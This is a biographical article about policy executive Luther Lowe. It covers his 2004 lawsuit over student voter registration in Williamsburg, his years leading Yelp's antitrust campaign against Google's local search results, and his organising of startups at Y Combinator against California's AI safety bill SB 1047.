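# Luther Lowe: from Yelp's campaign against Google to head of public policy at Y Combinator

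## Early life, the Williamsburg voting case and the first years at Yelp

Luther Lowe is an American public policy executive, best known for a long campaign against Google's search business and, more recently, for organising startups against a California bill on AI safety. In 2008 he joined Yelp, a website and app where people review restaurants, plumbers, dentists and other local businesses, and he led its public policy work from 2011. In October 2023 he became head of public policy at Y Combinator, a San Francisco accelerator that invests small sums in batches of new startups and trains their founders. Its past investments include Airbnb and Stripe.

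Much of Lowe's career concerns self-preferencing, a platform's practice of favouring its own products or services over those of rivals that depend on the platform. He spent years presenting lawmakers in the United States and Europe with the example of a search engine that places its own restaurant reviews above Yelp's. He learned the work at Yelp, which had an obvious stake in the outcome, and then took it to Y Combinator, which tries to speak for hundreds of startups whose interests do not always agree.

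Most of what is public about Lowe's upbringing comes from Lowe himself, chiefly through Bloomberg's October 2024 profile, *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe*. He grew up in Arkansas, where his parents were teachers, and they sent him to his grandparents in Washington every summer. His grandmother worked for Senator Robert Byrd, and his grandfather had been an aide to Senator William Fulbright. Lowe recalled them putting him in a clip-on tie and walking him around the Capitol, which suggests that he was familiar with the legislature from an early age.

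Lowe studied government at the College of William & Mary in Williamsburg, Virginia, and in 2004 he went to court for the right to vote there.

### Four students and a questionnaire

In January 2004 Lowe and three other William & Mary students, Serene Alami, Seth Saunders and Rob Forrest, announced that they would run for Williamsburg City Council. Steins (2004) pointed out in *University Students Try City Council Takeover* that three of the council's five seats were open, so a student slate could in principle have won a majority. The students objected to the city's limit on how many unrelated people could rent a house together, and complained that someone at a council meeting had called them "a blight" on the community.

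*Rules may prevent William & Mary students from running for office* (Meyers and Pappa, 2004) reported that a candidate had to be a registered voter in the city, and that in February none of the four was. Virginia law required a voter to have a "domicile" in the state and in the precinct, which means living in a place and intending to stay there indefinitely. A student can easily show a lease, but the intention to stay is harder to show because the student may well leave after graduation. A 1979 US Supreme Court decision let students vote where they attended college if they established residency, but what counted as residency remained unclear. The State Board of Elections left the judgement to local officials.

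Local registrars in Virginia judged students' residency differently. In Charlottesville, home of the University of Virginia, the registrar's office accepted a dormitory address. In Williamsburg, the office gave applicants whose residency it doubted a two-page form with about 25 questions on housing, tax status, car registration, property and previous voter registrations. Lowe recalled being asked whether he attended church in the town. "The voter registrar said the reason I had to fill out" the form "was because I was a student," he told Woods and Ryan (2004) in *Young Voters Face Hurdles to Voting, Working at Polls*. The office then told Lowe, Alami and Saunders to register where their parents lived, because their parents claimed them as tax dependents.

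The students and their lawyers at the Virginia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, thought this was aimed at the candidates. Kent Willis, the branch's director, told The Cavalier Daily (*W&M student denied voter registration*, 2004) that registrars in two other Virginia college towns, Fredericksburg in 2000 and Blacksburg in 2002, had also begun refusing students just as students mobilised. About three years later, *Disenfranchisement dilemma*, an opinion column in the William & Mary student newspaper, The Flat Hat, claimed that any student could register before 2004 and that fewer than 15 out of hundreds succeeded afterwards. The column also likens the city to the Soviet Union, so its numbers need some caution.

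David Andrews, the Williamsburg registrar, defended the practice on narrower grounds. "It's a very gray area," he told The Cavalier Daily (*Registrar says two W&M students can register, vote*, 2004), adding that each registrar had to decide whether an applicant met the state code. The timing does not show whether the scrutiny was meant to protect anybody's seat, since a registrar might look harder at student applications simply because many arrived at once. *Isn't It Terrible That All These Students Are Voting?* (Cain, 2024) traces the worry about students voting in college towns to before the ratification of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971.

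### Eight days in two courts

The best account of the federal litigation is the Federal Judicial Center's *Voter Registration for College Students* (2023), a case study by the research arm of the federal courts, based on docket sheets and local newspapers. Candidates had to file their papers by Tuesday 2 March 2004. Saunders sued in federal court on Thursday 26 February, and three more students, including Lowe and Alami, filed a similar complaint, *Lowe v. Davis*, the next day. The third was probably Forrest, the only other declared candidate, although the ACLU's releases mention only three student plaintiffs across both suits. All the students asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would have put them on the voter rolls before the deadline.

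Judge Raymond Jackson heard the motions on 1 and 2 March and ruled against the students. He found that they had not sufficiently shown that the registrar was wrong to treat them as non-residents. The Federal Judicial Center dates the ruling to 8 March, but the ACLU of Virginia announced it on 2 March and a Richmond newspaper reported it on 3 March. The later date would also put the ruling after the state court's decision of 5 March, although the federal ruling sent the students to that court. Jackson most likely ruled aloud at the hearing and issued the written order the following week.

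Jackson advised Lowe and Alami to try the Circuit Court in Williamsburg, a state court. He made clear that if they won there, the registrar should accept their candidacy petitions even though the deadline would have passed. Saunders could not do the same, having missed the time limit for a state appeal.

On 5 March the state judge ordered the registrar to register Lowe and let him stand for election in May, but ruled against Alami. The ACLU's *Judge Orders Registrar to Allow Virginia Student to Register to Vote* (2004) is the fullest contemporary account of the order. The ACLU represented Lowe, but the Federal Judicial Center confirms both rulings, citing two newspaper reports.

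Lowe paid in-state tuition and, according to a later ACLU release, lived in Williamsburg all year. The Cavalier Daily reported that the judge ruled for him because his parents were in Arkansas and he had committed to six years in the Virginia National Guard. Alami lived and worked in Williamsburg and had registered a car there. She argued that seeking a four-year council seat showed she intended to remain, but the judge ruled against her, holding that it did not prove she would stay for an "unlimited time".

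The distinction is a little odd, because enlisting in the state's Guard ties a person to Virginia but not particularly to Williamsburg. In Lowe's case the alternative home was Arkansas, so his enlistment was good evidence for Virginia. Alami's alternative was Roanoke, which is also in Virginia, so no tie to the state could have helped her. Based on those reported reasons, Lowe won on unusual personal facts, and other students could use little of the ruling in their own cases.

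Alami's lawyers asked the Virginia Supreme Court in June to hear her case. Before the court ruled, she and Saunders got driver's licences at their Williamsburg addresses, and in October the registrar accepted them both. The federal suits ended in a settlement. "The students got what they wanted," Willis said in an ACLU of Virginia release, but the organisation conceded that the wider obstacles remained. They were still there in 2006, when the ACLU again offered help to William & Mary students whose registrations had been rejected and the college's president criticised the registrar by email to the whole student body. A bill to fix the problem had just failed in the state legislature.

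### The May 2004 ballot

Lowe won the right to be on the ballot but does not seem to have appeared on it. Each voter in the contest could choose three candidates. The Virginia Department of Elections' *2004 May 4 General Election* page lists Michael "Mickey" Chohany, and the department's other pages put the field at six. Those pages also place Clyde A. Haulman, Robert Ryan Chin Forrest, C Russell Tabb, David R. Lamson and Paul Thomas Freiling in the race, which accounts for all six candidates.

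It is unclear why Lowe was not on the ballot two months after the court order. He may have withdrawn, or his petition may have fallen short. Forrest, who had left college and moved off campus to run, was the only one of the original four to reach the ballot.

He lost. The six totals were 1,215, 1,099, 986, 771, 305 and 297 votes, and the official table has no names beside them, but the other records supply most of the answer:

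- Haulman won, according to his own entry.
- Freiling almost certainly won, since The Flat Hat's *Beato loses to Freiling, Haulman, Knudson* calls him the incumbent four years later.
- The third seat probably went to Chohany. The department heads each contest with one candidate's name, and in 2008 that was the person who came first.

Whatever the exact order, Forrest finished at least 215 votes short of a seat.

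The state dates the council election to 4 May 2004, but some accounts from the time differ. Woods and Ryan put it in the spring of 2003, and Steins gave the day as 5 May. In autumn 2004, The GW Hatchet's *Students encouraged to vote on campus* referred to elections in which Lowe "was running", which describes his plans in February better than the ballot in May.

In 2010 Scott Foster became the first William & Mary student elected to the council, according to the college. Registration had been only part of the difficulty. By the 2008 election a new registrar was in office and about 1,400 students had registered to vote, yet the student candidate, Matt Beato, came fifth of six with 893 votes. The Flat Hat estimated that fewer than 30 per cent of the registered students had voted for him, and a student official blamed exams, departures for the summer and apathy.

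### The Student Voting Rights Campaign

In the summer of 2004, Lowe and several others founded the Student Voting Rights Campaign, a nonpartisan group for students who had trouble registering in their college towns. Lowe told The GW Hatchet that similar stories from across the country had convinced him the group was needed. It gave students information, wrote letters and made calls on their behalf, and helped them find lawyers when necessary. Its partners included the ACLU, the youth voting group Rock the Vote and the New Voters Project. Alami had joined by October.

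A 2001 Salisbury University study cited by the Hatchet found that only four states (Wisconsin, Louisiana, North Carolina and Iowa) had laws explicitly letting students choose where to register, while 21 had restrictive rules or practices. Lowe said that the group received calls and emails daily and that Virginia and New Hampshire were particular trouble spots. He told the paper that both College Republicans and College Democrats supported the work, adding, "I don't think it's a partisan issue."

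It is unclear how many students the campaign got onto the rolls, and the account of its activity comes from Lowe himself. Still, the article is useful evidence of how he worked at about 22. He had started with a private dispute with a city office, found other people with the same complaint, and recruited larger organisations that had their own reasons to care. He described the coalition as a lobbyist would, telling The GW Hatchet that groups that wanted more young people to vote had "a strong incentive to participate with us".

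Twenty years later, Lowe told Bloomberg that the Williamsburg fight had inspired a "love of David-Goliath fights" that lasted through his career. The story suits his job of representing small companies against large ones, so he may have tidied it up, but the 2004 documents show that the fight happened and that Lowe was a leading party to it.

### From General Clark's staff to Yelp's

Evidence for the next few years is thinner and comes mainly from *Luther Lowe*, a speaker biography from Lowe's time at Yelp, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Speakers generally supply such biographies themselves or through their employers. According to this one, Lowe earned a bachelor's degree in government at William & Mary and worked as a special assistant to Wesley Clark, the retired four-star general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe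 and sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2004. It gives no dates for either. Lowe was a senior in the autumn of 2004, so he probably graduated in 2005, and he worked for Clark before 2008.

In 2008 he moved to San Francisco and joined Yelp, then a young company, as an account executive on its sales team. About a year later he became manager of business outreach and built a department that, in the words of his company biography, "educates small business owners about the importance of Yelp". Restaurant owners do not choose to be reviewed, and somebody had to explain to them what the site was for and why they should want to be on it.

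Lowe moved into public policy in 2011, after three years on the commercial side of the company, dealing with the businesses that Yelp depended on. Bloomberg's profile also gives 2008 as his start date, while the dates of the two later moves come from the biography. He eventually returned to Washington for Yelp and later became vice president of public policy, responsible for the company's dealings with policymakers worldwide. By then the largest part of the work was Yelp's dispute with Google.

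## Yelp's campaign against Google, 2011 to 2023

Lowe's dispute with Google was about the layout of its search results page. When someone searched for "steakhouse New York" on a phone, a map and a list of restaurants filled the screen, with opening hours, star ratings and customer reviews from Google's own local service. The organic results, which are the links returned by Google's general ranking algorithm, started below that and included Yelp. The New York Times used this example in a 2017 article, which Business Standard republished as *Yelp's six-year grudge against Google*. Yelp objected that Google put its own listings at the top without ranking them by the algorithm it applied to everyone else, and said that few people look beyond the first result or two.

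Google replied that people on phones want an answer, not a link to another site where they may have to type the question again.

Yelp and Google competed to sell advertising aimed at people looking for local businesses, and Google supplied a large share of Yelp's visitors. Some business owners had accused Yelp of showing bad reviews more prominently when they did not buy its ads, which Yelp denied. According to Business Standard, Yelp complained to regulators more to hold Google off while Yelp grew than to win a final victory.

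### From partner to opponent

Lowe gave the fullest account of how the dispute began in an October 2020 podcast interview, transcribed in The Intercept's *Want to Know About Google's Anti-Competitive Behavior?*. In 2005 Yelp licensed snippets of its reviews to Google, which displayed them in a box above the ordinary links and sent readers to Yelp. Two years later, when the licence was about to expire, Google added a button inviting people to write reviews for Google. Yelp let the licence expire and accepted appearing only in the ordinary links.

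Google tried to buy Yelp in late 2009, but Yelp chose to stay independent. After that, Lowe said, Google copied Yelp's reviews without linking to Yelp or crediting it. Android phones sold in 2010 came with a Google app that users could not delete, which displayed Yelp reviews as part of Google's listings. When Yelp protested, Google said Yelp could remove its site from Google's search engine, which would have cut off most of Yelp's traffic.

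Yelp made its complaints about Google public in July 2011, at a conference of state attorneys general attended by about 35 state agencies. Lowe said that Marissa Mayer, who then ran local search at Google, phoned Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, the next day to say that Google would stop using other sites' content. Lowe concluded that "the A-word", meaning antitrust, "is like the only thing that Google respects." This account is Lowe's own, given nine years later. The conference was also not the only pressure on Google, which had confirmed a federal antitrust investigation in June 2011.

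The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce US antitrust law, ran that investigation. In January 2013 it closed the part about search results without bringing a case. It concluded that Google had changed its results page mainly to improve it for users, even if the changes hurt rivals. Google promised to let other sites keep their content out of its specialised services. In September 2017 Yelp complained to the FTC that Google had broken this promise by using Yelp's photographs in its own business listings. The complaint does not appear to have led to a case.

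The inquiry did leave Yelp with some useful evidence. In 2015 The Wall Street Journal published part of an internal FTC staff memo from August 2012, which the agency had released by accident. Lowe later relied on two things in it:

- A Google executive had listed the dangers of not building specialised search services. They included lost traffic, and lost revenue in valuable categories such as travel.
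- Google kept a list of rival sites, Yelp among them. When one of them ranked well in the organic results, Google took this as a sign that the user wanted a local business, and placed its own box above the rival's link.

Lowe called the second practice "smoking gun evidence". It does look bad, but a high ranking for Yelp is a good clue that somebody is looking for a restaurant, and Google needed some way to guess when a map would help. It is harder to explain why the box then showed only Google's reviews. The FTC's staff had also recommended against suing over the placement of Google's own services, although they favoured a case over copied content. Lowe left out the recommendation against suing when he cited the memo to the Senate.

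### The 2015 experiment

The FTC had closed its inquiry, reasoning that Google's results page served users, so Yelp needed evidence that the page served them badly. A group of consumer organisations and local search companies had commissioned a browser add-on called Focus on the User. It kept Google's local box but filled it with the top results from Google's organic ranking, so Yelp, TripAdvisor and others could appear there.

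Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised the FTC, and Michael Luca, an economist at Harvard Business School, worked with Yelp's data team to use the tool in a randomised trial, which showed some people Google's usual box and others the open version. Wu and Luca found that users were 45 per cent more likely to engage with the results that included outside content. Lowe later put the figure at about 40 per cent, citing a version of the paper from September 2015. Both figures are relative increases, so if 20 in 100 people had clicked on Google's box, a 45 per cent increase would mean 29 in 100 clicking on the open version.

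One strength of the design is random assignment, which means that the difference came from the page and not from the kind of person looking at it. Another is that Google's algorithm, rather than Yelp, chose which sites went into the open box.

But Yelp paid Wu for the work, and Yelp staff were co-authors. When Lowe described the experiment to the Senate in 2020, he named the two professors and their universities but didn't mention the payment or the Yelp co-authors.

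Ingram (2015), in the Fortune article *Why Yelp's anti-competitive case against Google is weak at best*, questioned whether clicks measure satisfaction. Google designed the box to give people what they need on the page, so a person who does not click may already have the answer. This objection is weaker here than it would be against a comparison with plain links, because both versions contained a box. For it to hold, Google's box would have to answer the question better at a glance than the other box did, and click rates alone cannot rule that out. They also do not show whether anyone ended up at a better steakhouse, and Lowe usually described the harm in those terms.

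Luca returned to the subject with Hyunjin Kim in *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying* (*Management Science*, 2019). They compared Google's conduct with Microsoft's decision to install its Internet Explorer browser in Windows. They argued that Google's exclusion of rival reviews may have helped its own review service gain ground, even though users preferred an open alternative that would have been easy to build.

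The same journal printed a reply, *Local Search Quality* (Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart, 2022). Fabien Curto Millet works for Google, and the other two work at economic consultancies. In the paper's 2019 version, the three called the experimental setup "fundamentally flawed". They also disputed that Google had decided on its own to exclude Yelp, because Google had acted on a cease-and-desist notice from Yelp.

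This last point is awkward for Yelp, but it fits Lowe's account better than it first seems to. Yelp wanted Google to stop republishing its reviews without credit, but that does not mean it wanted to be kept out of the box entirely. The add-on showed how Google could include other sites while sending people to them. The economists' argument is stronger if they mean that Google could not have carried on as before.

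### Brussels

Yelp also took its complaint to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and joined other American companies in signing a letter that urged regulators to act against Google. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google $2.7 billion, then its largest antitrust fine, for favouring Google's own shopping service over rivals.

The decision did not concern local search, which the Commission was examining separately. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said that each complaint needed its own assessment, but that the Commission would now treat Google as dominant. That helped Yelp, because dominance is the first thing a complainant has to establish. The EU's highest court upheld the shopping fine in September 2024. The Commission issued no equivalent decision on local search while Lowe was at Yelp.

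### The Senate testimony of March 2020

On 10 March 2020 Lowe appeared before the Senate's antitrust subcommittee in place of Stoppelman, who had stayed in San Francisco because of the coronavirus outbreak. Lowe (2020), in *Self-Preferencing by Dominant Internet Platforms*, worried that the Justice Department and the states were looking only at Google's advertising technology, and he told the senators that investigating Google without search was like investigating Standard Oil without oil.

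In Lowe's account, Google began as a "turnstile" that sent people on to other sites. Its co-founder Larry Page said in 2004 that Google wanted to get people out to the right site as fast as possible. Lowe said that Google changed course once it dominated general search. Specialised sites such as Yelp could not replace Google entirely, but people could learn to use them instead for certain searches, including very profitable ones. Lowe argued that Google favoured its own services to prevent this.

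Lowe compared Google's conduct to Microsoft's in the antitrust case of the late 1990s. Microsoft had used Windows to hold back rival browsers because it feared that browsers might one day weaken Windows. Lowe argued that Google was likewise attacking a small neighbouring market to protect a large one, and that existing antitrust law forbade this.

The testimony is strongest when it answers Google's claim that the box helped users. Lowe separated the decision to create the box from the decisions to put it above every other link and to keep rivals out of it. He accepted that some boxes are useful. A person who types "2+2" should see a 4 and doesn't need a link to a calculator. But a search for a good paediatrician has no single correct answer, and a box at the top of the page could hold reviews from several sites just as easily as from one. Google's argument about convenience supports creating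 the box and putting it first, but has little bearing on whether to keep rivals out.

Some of the other evidence was weaker. Lowe said that Google produced at least a billion "degraded" results a week in the United States. According to an endnote, he started with 38.5 billion weekly searches worldwide, took 7 per cent as the American share of internet users and 90 per cent as Google's share of the US market, and assumed that 40 per cent of searches were local. The result, about 0.97 billion, estimates how many local searches Americans made on Google each week. It measures harm only if every one of those searches returned a worse result than it should have.

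Lowe's figures also varied. He told the Senate that about 70 percent of local searches on smartphones led people to Google's own pages, and seven months later he told The Intercept that the share was "like 80 percent".

On quality, he alleged that Google's ranking system had once placed Google's own review pages dozens of pages down the results, and that Google removed them from its index after antitrust authorities saw this. He also joked about Bullfeathers, a bar near the Capitol, leaving the senators to decide whether Google's 4.1 stars or Yelp's 3 was right, though one bar is not much evidence about millions of reviews.

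Lowe mainly asked for enforcement. He told the subcommittee that the FTC's 2013 decision had "not aged well" and that Google's engineers could easily let other sites into the box. His written answers two weeks later, *Questions for the Record* (Lowe, 2020), also backed a new bill from Senators Cory Booker, Amy Klobuchar and Richard Blumenthal. He said it would shift the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to show that their conduct did not exclude rivals. Lowe answered "No" when Booker asked whether anyone could successfully build a company like Yelp today.

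Congress came closer to a direct ban with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate in October 2021. It would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. By then the European Union had adopted its own ban in the Digital Markets Act.

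### A shoestring operation

Yelp ran the campaign on a small budget. In 2017 it worked out of a rented co-working space in Washington, and Lowe told the Times it was "a shoestring operation". By late 2019 Yelp had a Washington office that was mostly a call centre, where Lowe was one of the few people working on Google.

Lowe had few staff but was persistent. He wrote constantly about Google on Twitter, appeared on television and podcasts, and ran a free newsletter called "This Week in Google Antitrust". Yelp once held a hackathon to build an alternative version of Google that it could show to regulators. The Times reported that Lowe also spent $3,000 on a stuffed elephant because Vestager had knitted it. He kept it in San Francisco, where Yelp had more room.

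In 2017 the Times article called Yelp "Google's most tenacious pest". In December 2019 the Washington Examiner applied the phrase to Lowe himself in a profile titled *Google's most tenacious pest*. The profile appeared in the week that Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts at Google's parent company. Lowe described the move on Twitter as "sprinting toward escape hatches as law enforcement closes in". He called Google's local content "a dumpster fire" and said that its ratings clustered so close to five stars that businesses must be praising themselves.

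Lowe also told the Washington Examiner that he had been a "huge Google fanboy" and that Google had inspired his move to Silicon Valley. He may well have meant it, but it also helped him, as a paid critic, to present Yelp's grievance as a defence of what Google used to be.

### Google asks for Lowe's documents

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, mainly over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. A group of states led by Colorado sued that December, and their complaint also covered Google's treatment of specialised search sites. In April 2021 Google sent Yelp a subpoena that suggests its lawyers considered Lowe influential. They sought, among other things, information about any payments to the academics who wrote the 2015 and 2019 papers.

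Yelp agreed to search Lowe's files but changed its mind in August. In its motion to compel Yelp to hand them over, Google (2021) told the court that Lowe had "conceived and advanced" Yelp's allegations and that these were a central part of the government's case. It compared a passage from his Senate testimony with a similar section of the states' complaint. Google also noted that two of the people whose files Yelp had offered instead of Lowe's were business school professors who were not current employees of the company.

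Yelp argued that the search would cost $55,000, that the First Amendment protected its contacts with other groups, and that Lowe had no personal knowledge of the facts in his statements. In a sworn declaration, Lowe said that Yelp's outside lawyers, or consultants working for them, had mainly drafted his presentations to the government. Google's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Production of Documents* (2021) argued that if lawyers wrote the presentations, Lowe's own emails were the best place to look for their basis. Google added that his statements had "plainly influenced" the complaints.

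Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Google wanted the files and benefited from presenting a government case as a competitor's project. Yelp wanted to withhold them, so it had to portray its chief spokesman as someone repeating other people's arguments. Lowe was clearly the public face of the argument and met the government's lawyers about it. The similarity between his testimony and the complaint shows that the states adopted Yelp's argument, but not who at Yelp or its law firm first thought of it.

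Jonathan Kanter, who became head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in November 2021, was one of the lawyers on Yelp's side in the subpoena correspondence. In a later letter, Google brought up Kanter's past clients, quoted the department's ethics rules and cited the dispute over Lowe's documents.

The dispute probably ended in an agreement. According to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), Judge Amit Mehta asked the two companies for repeated progress reports in November 2021 and told them to file briefs by 24 November if they could not settle. They filed their last joint report on 17 November and no briefs after that. It is unclear whether Yelp handed over any of Lowe's files.

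### How the cases came out

Lowe had said on the podcast that he hoped the Justice Department's suit would cover the quality of local results. Only the states challenged Google's treatment of sites like Yelp, and in August 2023 Mehta rejected that part of their case before trial. The states had to show harm to competition in general search or search advertising, and he found no evidence that Google's treatment of specialised sites had caused any. Losing visitors hurts Yelp, but it does not obviously make it harder for a general search engine such as Microsoft's Bing to compete with Google.

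On 5 August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. The ruling rested on the default contracts. Lowe had wanted such a defeat for Google for over a decade, but his own argument was no longer part of the case. In September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The order does not require Google to open its local box to other sites. Google has appealed.

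Yelp filed its own suit in a California federal court on 28 August 2024, ten months after Lowe had left the company. Its claim was about local search itself, which avoided the gap that had caused the states' version to fail. In April 2025, according to MLex's *Google motion to dismiss Yelp's antitrust lawsuit granted in part* (2025), the judge dismissed the claim that Google had illegally tied local search to general search, but let Yelp proceed with its claims that Google had monopolised local search and had tried to monopolise search advertising. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true.

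The two sides were still fighting over evidence a year later. On 22 April 2026, the judge found Google's demand for documents on Yelp's research and development spending too broad, according to *Google Loses Bid For Yelp R&D Info In Antitrust Defense* (Eslinger, 2026).

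## The move to Y Combinator and the campaign against California's AI bill

Lowe came to Y Combinator through Kim-Mai Cutler, a partner at the venture capital firm Initialized Capital and former journalist, who introduced him to Garry Tan. Tan had co-founded Initialized in 2012 and later became head of Y Combinator. According to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*, Lowe spent time with Tan in November 2022 during a trip to Capitol Hill, and the two stayed in touch. Tan announced Lowe's appointment in October 2023.

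Y Combinator had occasionally taken sides on legislation before. For example, it opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill. Tan wanted to do this more actively. Soon after hiring Lowe, according to Bloomberg, he warned startups that politics would affect them whether or not they cared about it.

Lowe had not yet finished a listening tour of Y Combinator's founders, so he gave Axios only three broad areas of work:

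- Access to talent, which included immigration and a ban on noncompete clauses (contract terms that stop employees from moving to a competitor).
- Access to markets, which meant antitrust and other regulatory barriers.
- AI, which more than half of the companies in the latest batch said they were working on.

Lowe also told Axios that the job would represent "the authentic voice of the startups". He said some Washington groups that claimed to do this were astroturfing, or disguising somebody else's campaign as a popular movement, but he declined to name them.

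### Advice for companies without a lobbyist

Part of Lowe's job was explaining what Y Combinator is. At a TechCrunch event in 2024, he described his role as something like "YC 101" for people in Washington, many of whom had never heard of the firm.

He also advised individual companies. He told Bloomberg that an engineer who walks into Washington asking for a lobbyist is "a sitting duck", because somebody will sell them the most expensive package. When Oma Care, a startup that tries to secure pay for family caregivers, needed a lobbyist, Lowe joined the video calls with the candidates and then told the founder which ones really knew the right officials.

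Lowe advised UpCodes, a startup, on how to fight a hostile bill in the US House of Representatives. Its chief executive, Garrett Reynolds, said he hadn't realised how serious the threat was until he talked to Lowe. The House did not pass the bill, and Reynolds told Bloomberg he had "no doubt" that it would have passed if Lowe had not stepped in. Reynolds is the only source for that claim. He was grateful for Lowe's help, and he could not know how each member would have voted without it.

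### What SB 1047 required

Lowe's largest campaign in the new job was against SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. Wiener wanted to reduce the risk that an advanced AI model would cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

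The bill applied to very few models. That June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) listed two requirements for a "covered" model: its training had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet reached the first threshold.

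Before training a covered model, its developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's attorney general could sue over violations and seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

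A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data. This mattered for the argument about startups. The company became a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations for the fine-tuning, and the June text set no minimum cost for this threshold.

### The founders' letter

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before Y Combinator had publicly commented on it. The firm opposed it on 21 June in a letter signed by more than 140 AI founders, as Gardiner and Korte reported in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* put the number at more than 130.

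Lowe called it a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". The speed is believable, since the Assembly's privacy committee had scheduled the bill for 18 June and Y Combinator can reach hundreds of founders directly. But somebody at the firm was clearly organising, because Y Combinator addressed its objections to the chairs of the two Assembly committees handling the bill, and Lowe, its head of policy, supplied the press statement.

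There may also have been two documents. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) describes a founders' letter and a separate letter from Y Combinator with the legal arguments, while most press accounts treat them as one. If there were two, the founders' signatures are weaker evidence that they had examined those arguments.

Lowe also went through the list of Y Combinator companies for those the bill might affect and asked them to write to the Assembly's Judiciary Committee. This is ordinary lobbying, and the founders may well have meant what they wrote. But his use of "grassroots" deserves some scepticism, because he prompted the letters and had accused other groups of astroturfing the year before.

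### Wiener's reply

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture capital firm, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He complained that Y Combinator had still not sent him detailed suggestions, although it had been among the first organisations he consulted in 2023. He then went through the letter's claims.

The letter's most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this false, and he was right. The letter was correct only in that the June text contained a criminal penalty for lying to the state. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an executive who made an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not have committed it. The penalty was later removed. In the version that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation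 for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, the executive signs a statement of compliance with no mention of perjury.

Wiener was also mostly right that the bill did not cover startups. A new company in an accelerator does not spend $100 million training a model. His defence was weaker on the fine-tuning rule. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, the rule's threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, still far beyond most startups. But computing gets cheaper, and without a minimum cost the rule could have reached smaller companies after a few years. The later text fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum.

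The opponents had a better argument about indirect harm. Many startups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download and modify. Meta, the biggest American company doing this, said the bill would discourage such releases because developers would fear being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies a developer still controlled, and the bill's text supports him. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable steps to stop modified versions of their models from causing a catastrophe, which is much harder once anyone can download the models. So a startup could have lost access to a free model even if the bill didn't apply to the startup itself. It is unclear whether Meta would have withheld its models, and the company had an interest in making the threat.

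Y Combinator also claimed, wrongly, that companies outside California would escape the rules, which would give AI companies a reason to leave. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is based.

Wiener overstated his case on liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general could also act on an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener was more persuasive in noting that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model had cost.

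The letter's most reasonable direct objection was to the computing threshold. Y Combinator said a fixed number of operations might soon be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Wiener wrote that he understood this concern and that, starting in 2027, a state agency would be able to change the number.

### The July event and the memo

Lowe invited every AI founder who lived in Wiener's district to Y Combinator's San Francisco headquarters in late July. More than 100 founders came and criticised the bill. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, attended. So did Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, who had been one of Yelp's lawyers in the dispute over Lowe's files.

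Their attendance made the event more prominent, but Khan did not endorse its cause. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 25 July 2024), she never mentioned SB 1047. She praised "open-weights" models, which startups can download and build on, for cutting costs and freeing small companies from the whims of large ones. This helped the opponents' argument about indirect harm, if one accepted that the bill would make such models rarer. Khan also warned that criminals were already using open models to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent.

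Wiener also spoke at Y Combinator that month, probably at the same event. He told the audience he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers. The AI company Anthropic had also asked for its removal, and the later text has no such division. The founders therefore had some chance to influence the bill, even though Y Combinator was trying to defeat it rather than amend it.

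Lowe wrote a memo about the discussion and made sure it circulated widely in Sacramento. He emphasised that most of the founders were Wiener's constituents, "running AI startups directly impacted by the proposed legislation". Pointing out that they were constituents was politically shrewd, because a senator has to listen to constituents. But the claim of direct impact is hard to reconcile with the bill's thresholds, since few if any of those startups could have been training models at a cost of $100 million.

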